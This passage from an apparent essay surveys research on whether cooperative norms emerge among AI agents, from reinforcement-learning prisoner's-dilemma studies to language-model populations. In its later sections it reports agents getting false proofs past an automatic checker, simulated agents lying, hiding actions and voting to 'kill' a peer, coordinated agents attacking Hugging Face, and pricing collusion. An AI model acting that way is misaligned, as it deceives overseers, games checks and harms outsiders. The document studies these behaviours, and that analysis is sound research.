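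Agents with this training learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. Agents ended in mutual defection when they met only other learners, and also when the experimenters told them at the start of each game who their partner was. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to work out who they were facing from their partner's behaviour.

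To explain why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against the random fixed players learned to identify its partner within a few rounds and switch to the best reply. This is called in-context learning, because the agent changes its behaviour within the game while the network's internal settings stay the same.

An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted. If Ann cooperates two times in five after Ben cooperates and never after he defects, a Ben who adapts to her will cooperate every time. She then gets 2.6 a round and he gets 0.2, the same unequal payoffs as in the folk theorem example. When Weis and colleagues froze the adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it and took a much larger share of the gains.

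Finally, two extortionate agents trained against each other. Each tried to push the other towards cooperation and responded to the other's pressure. Both became more cooperative within individual games, and with further training they cooperated almost throughout. In the mixed population, all these pressures operate together. The random players keep agents adaptable, which makes extorting them profitable. When two agents try to extort each other, they end up sharing the gains from cooperation.

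An agent that is told who its partner is does not need to adapt during the game, so its partner cannot gain by shaping how it adapts. Here, as in the work of Kreps and colleagues on doubt about a partner's type, selfish agents cooperated because they did not know whom they were facing. Their uncertainty was only partly risk in Knight's sense, because the random players came from one fixed distribution throughout training but the other learners kept changing.

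The result is less reliable with one of the two learning methods that Weis and colleagues used. Both methods led to cooperation in the mixed population. In the staged experiments, however, agents that used the more standard method, advantage actor-critic, at first moved towards cooperation but sometimes fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to much larger models, which also learn in context and train on varied data, but their experiments cover only one two-player game.

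The designers supplied the variety of partners, some of which happened to reward cooperation. They did not themselves reward the agents for cooperating, give them reputations or seed the population with reciprocators. The agents learned something narrower than a norm of cooperating. Partway through training, an agent mostly defected when it recognised a fixed partner that did not respond as tit for tat does. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, it cooperated with partners that could punish defection and exploited the rest.

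## What populations of language models do

Unlike the reinforcement-learning agents, which started from nothing, a language model has already been trained on human writing before it plays its first game. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. That text includes many discussions of fairness, gossip and broken promises. It probably also includes descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, advice to play tit for tat, and the results of many experiments that researchers later repeat on the model.

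Developers then usually train the model on human approval. In a common method, human raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the finished model cooperates, it may be repeating what people wrote or doing what the raters liked. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence about whether a rational agent would come to cooperate on its own.

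The experiments have two other weaknesses. Researchers usually tell a model that it will earn points or money, but nothing happens to the model if it earns less, so giving points away may not be a sacrifice. Most populations also consist of copies of one model, so agreement among them is weak evidence that agents with different histories would agree.

Researchers can still use language models to study narrower questions, such as whether agents' inherited norms survive long reasoning, competition and pressure from other agents, and who benefits from those norms.

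### Norms as patterns to complete

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people follow norms in much the same way as language models continue a text. It describes a person as a network that has absorbed a culture and acts by completing patterns. In this theory, people more often ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They less often act as a rational chooser would, by listing the options, predicting what would follow from each, and picking the one with the highest expected value.

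For example, suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. But if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she most likely eats the banana. If she remembers that apples are forbidden, that also affects what she does in many other situations. The theory does not need to assign a value to the apple, to Bob's friendship or to obedience.

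In Leibo and colleagues' theory, approval or disapproval is information that anyone who sees or hears of it can use, whereas for a reinforcement-learning agent, a frown matters because it lowers the agent's reward. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, you don't punish the prime minister, but your friend learns what you expect of prime ministers.

One conjecture is that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, and another is that populations will tend to keep the norms they have. Both fit the rule "do what the community approves of", which agents can follow without working out that it is useful. In the theory, even rational choice is a norm that some communities teach and enforce. For instance, economists learn to compare expected values, and journals reject papers that break the accepted axioms.

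If the theory is right, agents could follow community approval without rationally working out the rule for themselves, which is the third step of the argument. But the theory gives little support to the fourth step, that the norms will be cooperative, because it allows norms with a wide range of content to arise and survive.

They argue that their theory is simpler than rational choice because it needs only one mechanism and no utility function. However, that mechanism is a network that has already learned a whole culture, so much of the complexity is now in the network. The theory also explains little about how culture began. It is hard to refute by observing what people do, because it can treat calculation as one more learned pattern.

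Researchers can at least check whether a model's behaviour changes when the payoffs change but the setting stays the same. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. Recent models that reason at length before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost every time in the harmony game. Older models without this ability adapted less well, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar pattern without understanding the payoffs. The newer models' success fits rational choice better, although Leibo and colleagues could reply that these models have learned the economists' pattern.

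### Reputations and conventions among models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether models would develop indirect reciprocity. In each round, a donor could give some of its resources to a recipient, who received twice the amount given. Donors could see how recipients had behaved earlier. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own.

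Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, only the Claude populations used this to raise their scores. Results also varied between runs of the same model. All the agents faced the same incentives, so the differences between models must have come from what each had learned in training.

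Models also respond to what they are told about a partner. In prisoner's dilemma experiments by de Melo and colleagues, models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner. The researchers first told the models that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. In an analysis that combined the three older models with earlier data from people, players cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive.

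But the models differed in how much they relied on this description. With the effects of the other factors removed, it explained 66% of the remaining variation in GPT-4o's cooperation, about 17% in Claude 3.5's, and less than 2% in people's. A false description would easily mislead a model that relies on it so heavily. The experiment tested only how models treat a partner with a reputation, not whether they would cooperate to protect their own reputation.

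In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied a coordination problem in which agents had no incentive to cheat. In each round, two agents chose names from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Populations of 24 to 200 agents still settled on a single name without a leader. A minority that consistently chose a different name could later switch the whole population to it.

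Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models recognised the game and recalled how it usually ends. This could explain why the agents expected to reach agreement, but it explains less well how they agreed on a particular name, because each agent still had to learn which name its partners were using. Even if the convention did emerge through play, the experiment shows only that agents can converge on a norm when everyone gains by matching the others, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. It does not show that agents will keep a norm when breaking it benefits them.

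### When models reason for longer

In several 2025 experiments, models cooperated less when they reasoned for longer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to play a single round of the common-pot game in groups of four. The researchers doubled the pot, so each contributor got back only half of its own contribution, but all four would double their points if everyone contributed.

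GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Li and Shirado then compared models that answer directly with models from the same developers that reason first. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Model without reasoning → model with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pot |
|---|---|---|
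| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Keeping the points is the best choice for a player maximizing its own points in a single round, so the reasoning models may simply have solved the problem better. But the framing of the game as a problem about their own earnings came from the models. In one trial, GPT-4o divided the decision into five steps, the last of which included making sure that the choice served its self-interest. A textbook would approach the game the same way, which fits the view that rational choice is itself a learned pattern. Longer reasoning does not always have this effect, since Claude's cooperation fell by only a few points.

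Some reasoning models were also less willing to enforce norms. When one player had treated another unfairly, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98 of 100 trials, and o1 did so in 59. Among the DeepSeek and Claude models, however, reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment.

Li and Shirado next had groups play ten rounds without telling them the number in advance. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too.

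Their paper's title refers to the claim that people give spontaneously and become greedy when they calculate. The large replication found little evidence of this effect, so the models may be less like people than the title suggests.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, as people had in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven agents played 15 rounds and could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. An agent in the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

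Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and chose that group only 28% of the time. The models that cooperated best hardly ever punished and mostly rewarded, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded.

The results for o3-mini, which can reason for a short, medium or long time, do not fit the paper's title neatly. Its average contribution rose with longer reasoning, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, which is less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The agents that reasoned longest used punishment more often relative to reward, which probably consumed much of their gains from cooperating.

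What the agent reasons about also matters. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues had groups of models share a resource, such as a fish stock, that would run out if they took too much. Most models exhausted it. They did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. This is also reasoning about consequences, but the consequences of a general rule.

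### The same reasoning ability, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models performed similarly in games where players needed to coordinate or think ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These results from more recent models do not support a simple rule that better reasoning reduces cooperation.

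A model's cooperation rate was more closely associated with its developer than with its size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four most capable models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. From one generation to the next, cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Reasoning made almost no difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning first and 26.5% of the time with it.

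We would expect this pattern if models get their cooperative habits from training and if skill at games does not determine which habits they have. It counts against the claim that capable agents converge on cooperation by reasoning. However, the developers do not fully disclose how they train their models, so Affonso could not identify which differences in training were responsible.

Defection was not always the more rational choice either. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, players got 3 points each for a round in which both cooperated and 1 each for a round in which both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. Two players that always defect earn 10 points each over the game, while two that cooperate until the last round and then defect earn 28 each. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start against almost everyone, which is the textbook solution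 for selfish players who are certain that the other is selfish too. But Kreps and colleagues argue that a selfish player who thinks its partner might reciprocate should often start by cooperating.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved more like such a player. It cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last. In its reasoning, it often wrote about trust and reputation until the last round, when it wrote about strategy and defection instead. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last, when their partners could no longer respond.

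The last round is a simple test of Byrnes's distinction between wanting approval and using it. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated as a means to an end, while the Claude models may have had some other reason. But Affonso notes that the Claude models might simply not have worked backwards from the end of the game. Defection in the final round also brings only a few imaginary points, and these models might behave differently when much more is at stake.

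Agents can also defect for reasons other than payoffs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without any loss to themselves, but some still withheld information. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position", and both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to describe their exchanges as trades, although the task involved no market. They seem to have applied business norms to a task that did not call for them. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld help on purpose but did badly because it made mistakes, so poor results do not always mean that agents are unwilling to cooperate.

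Remembering more can also reduce cooperation, even though agents need some memory to reciprocate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning explicitly. It cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, 59% with ten, and 25% with eighty. Under the same condition, three other models cooperated almost every time however many rounds they could see. Longer records may reduce cooperation because they are more likely to contain a defection, which some models keep responding to. Results varied widely between runs at some record lengths, and GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation did not decline steadily.

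### A hundred agents and a way to cheat

Agents in larger groups can do more than cooperate or defect. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read each other's accepted proofs. Their instructions told them not to cheat. But the first accepted answer closed a problem to everyone else, so an honest agent could lose a problem to one that cheated.

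After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. Over about 27 minutes, the method spread, and agents used it to claim the other 34 problems. About 9% of agents cheated as soon as they learned how, and another 5% did so after first following the rules. About 24% raised the alarm, and 62% never found out.

Of the agents that knew about the cheating, nearly two thirds reported it and just over a third joined in. All were copies of one model with the same instructions, so the difference probably came from what each agent had seen and done. Some that began honestly saw the checker accept false proofs and came to treat its decisions as the real rules, while the agents that reported the cheating followed the written instructions.

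The agents that objected warned others, filed reports and proposed better checks. Some argued that cheats should lose their credit. One stopped working until someone fixed the checker, and another left the experiment after reporting the problem. Such agents gave up the chance to solve more problems, so they were not second-order free-riders. But they could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. Their disapproval alone did not stop the cheating, as we would expect if the cheats cared more about credit than about what the others thought.

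The researchers had not told the agents to report one another, and they described the reporting as emergent norm enforcement. But the instructions already contained the norm. The agents also had a channel for reporting problems, and human writing contains many accounts of people who expose wrongdoing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models will enforce a norm they have been given than that they would invent one.

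### Simulated societies

The startup Emergence AI has run longer simulations. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that short tests miss changes in behaviour and government that develop over weeks. In the first version of the simulation, agents could vote on proposals and commit crimes.

Fortune (2026) reported very different results for different models. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept order and all survived. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but their simulation lasted just seven days, so a low crime rate did not mean the society was doing well.

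Almost unanimous votes are also hard to interpret, because the Claude agents may have made good proposals or may have approved whatever another agent suggested. The simulation that combined several models had the most disagreement and the most substantial debate, so agreement there would probably have been better evidence that a proposal was good.

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes the second version, which lasted 16 days. Emergence AI created seven identical worlds run by different models and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. According to the company, agents gave in to social pressure and tried to hide what they were doing. In one case, they accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent.

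If this account is accurate, the vote resembles an informational cascade, and community approval led the agents to harm one of their members. But Emergence AI, which sells help with building AI applications, designed the simulation and chose which incidents to publicise. The reported incidents show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often, or whether it would recur under slightly different conditions.

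### Cooperation against outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately but had begun to communicate and share what they found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report on the incident by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

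Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one of METR's cases, in which an agent at first doubted whether it should sacrifice the rest of its running time. After other agents repeatedly encouraged it, it agreed to carry out an experiment that would end its run.

Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggests three possible explanations. Models may give in to repeated requests because developers train them to be agreeable. They may also imitate the many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing. Finally, developers may have trained them in groups and rewarded them for reaching a shared goal. We cannot tell from this case which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether the agent valued its own success. If it only wanted some copy of itself to find the answer, it would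 have lost little by ending its own run.

On any of these explanations, the agent did what its community wanted and helped the other members, but their joint activity harmed people outside the group. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it, though it is not yet clear how strongly this behaviour spread from one agent to another. The agents took their peers' behaviour as a guide to what was acceptable, although those peers had no better grounds for judging that than they did.

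Agents can also harm outsiders through the prices they set. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that models setting prices for competing sellers soon charged more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to collude. Suppose two sellers each raise their price by 1 and each still sell 50 units. Each seller gains 50, and their customers lose 100 in total. If the community consists of the two sellers, high prices are a cooperative norm, because both sellers are better off when they both keep prices high.

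The definition of a cooperative norm counts only members of the community, so an agent can follow such a norm faithfully and still do great harm to outsiders. Whether the agent protects outsiders depends on whose approval it considers besides the community's. In the DeepMind experiment, the agents that reported cheating sided with the researchers, who wanted genuine proofs, against other agents that claimed credit for false ones.
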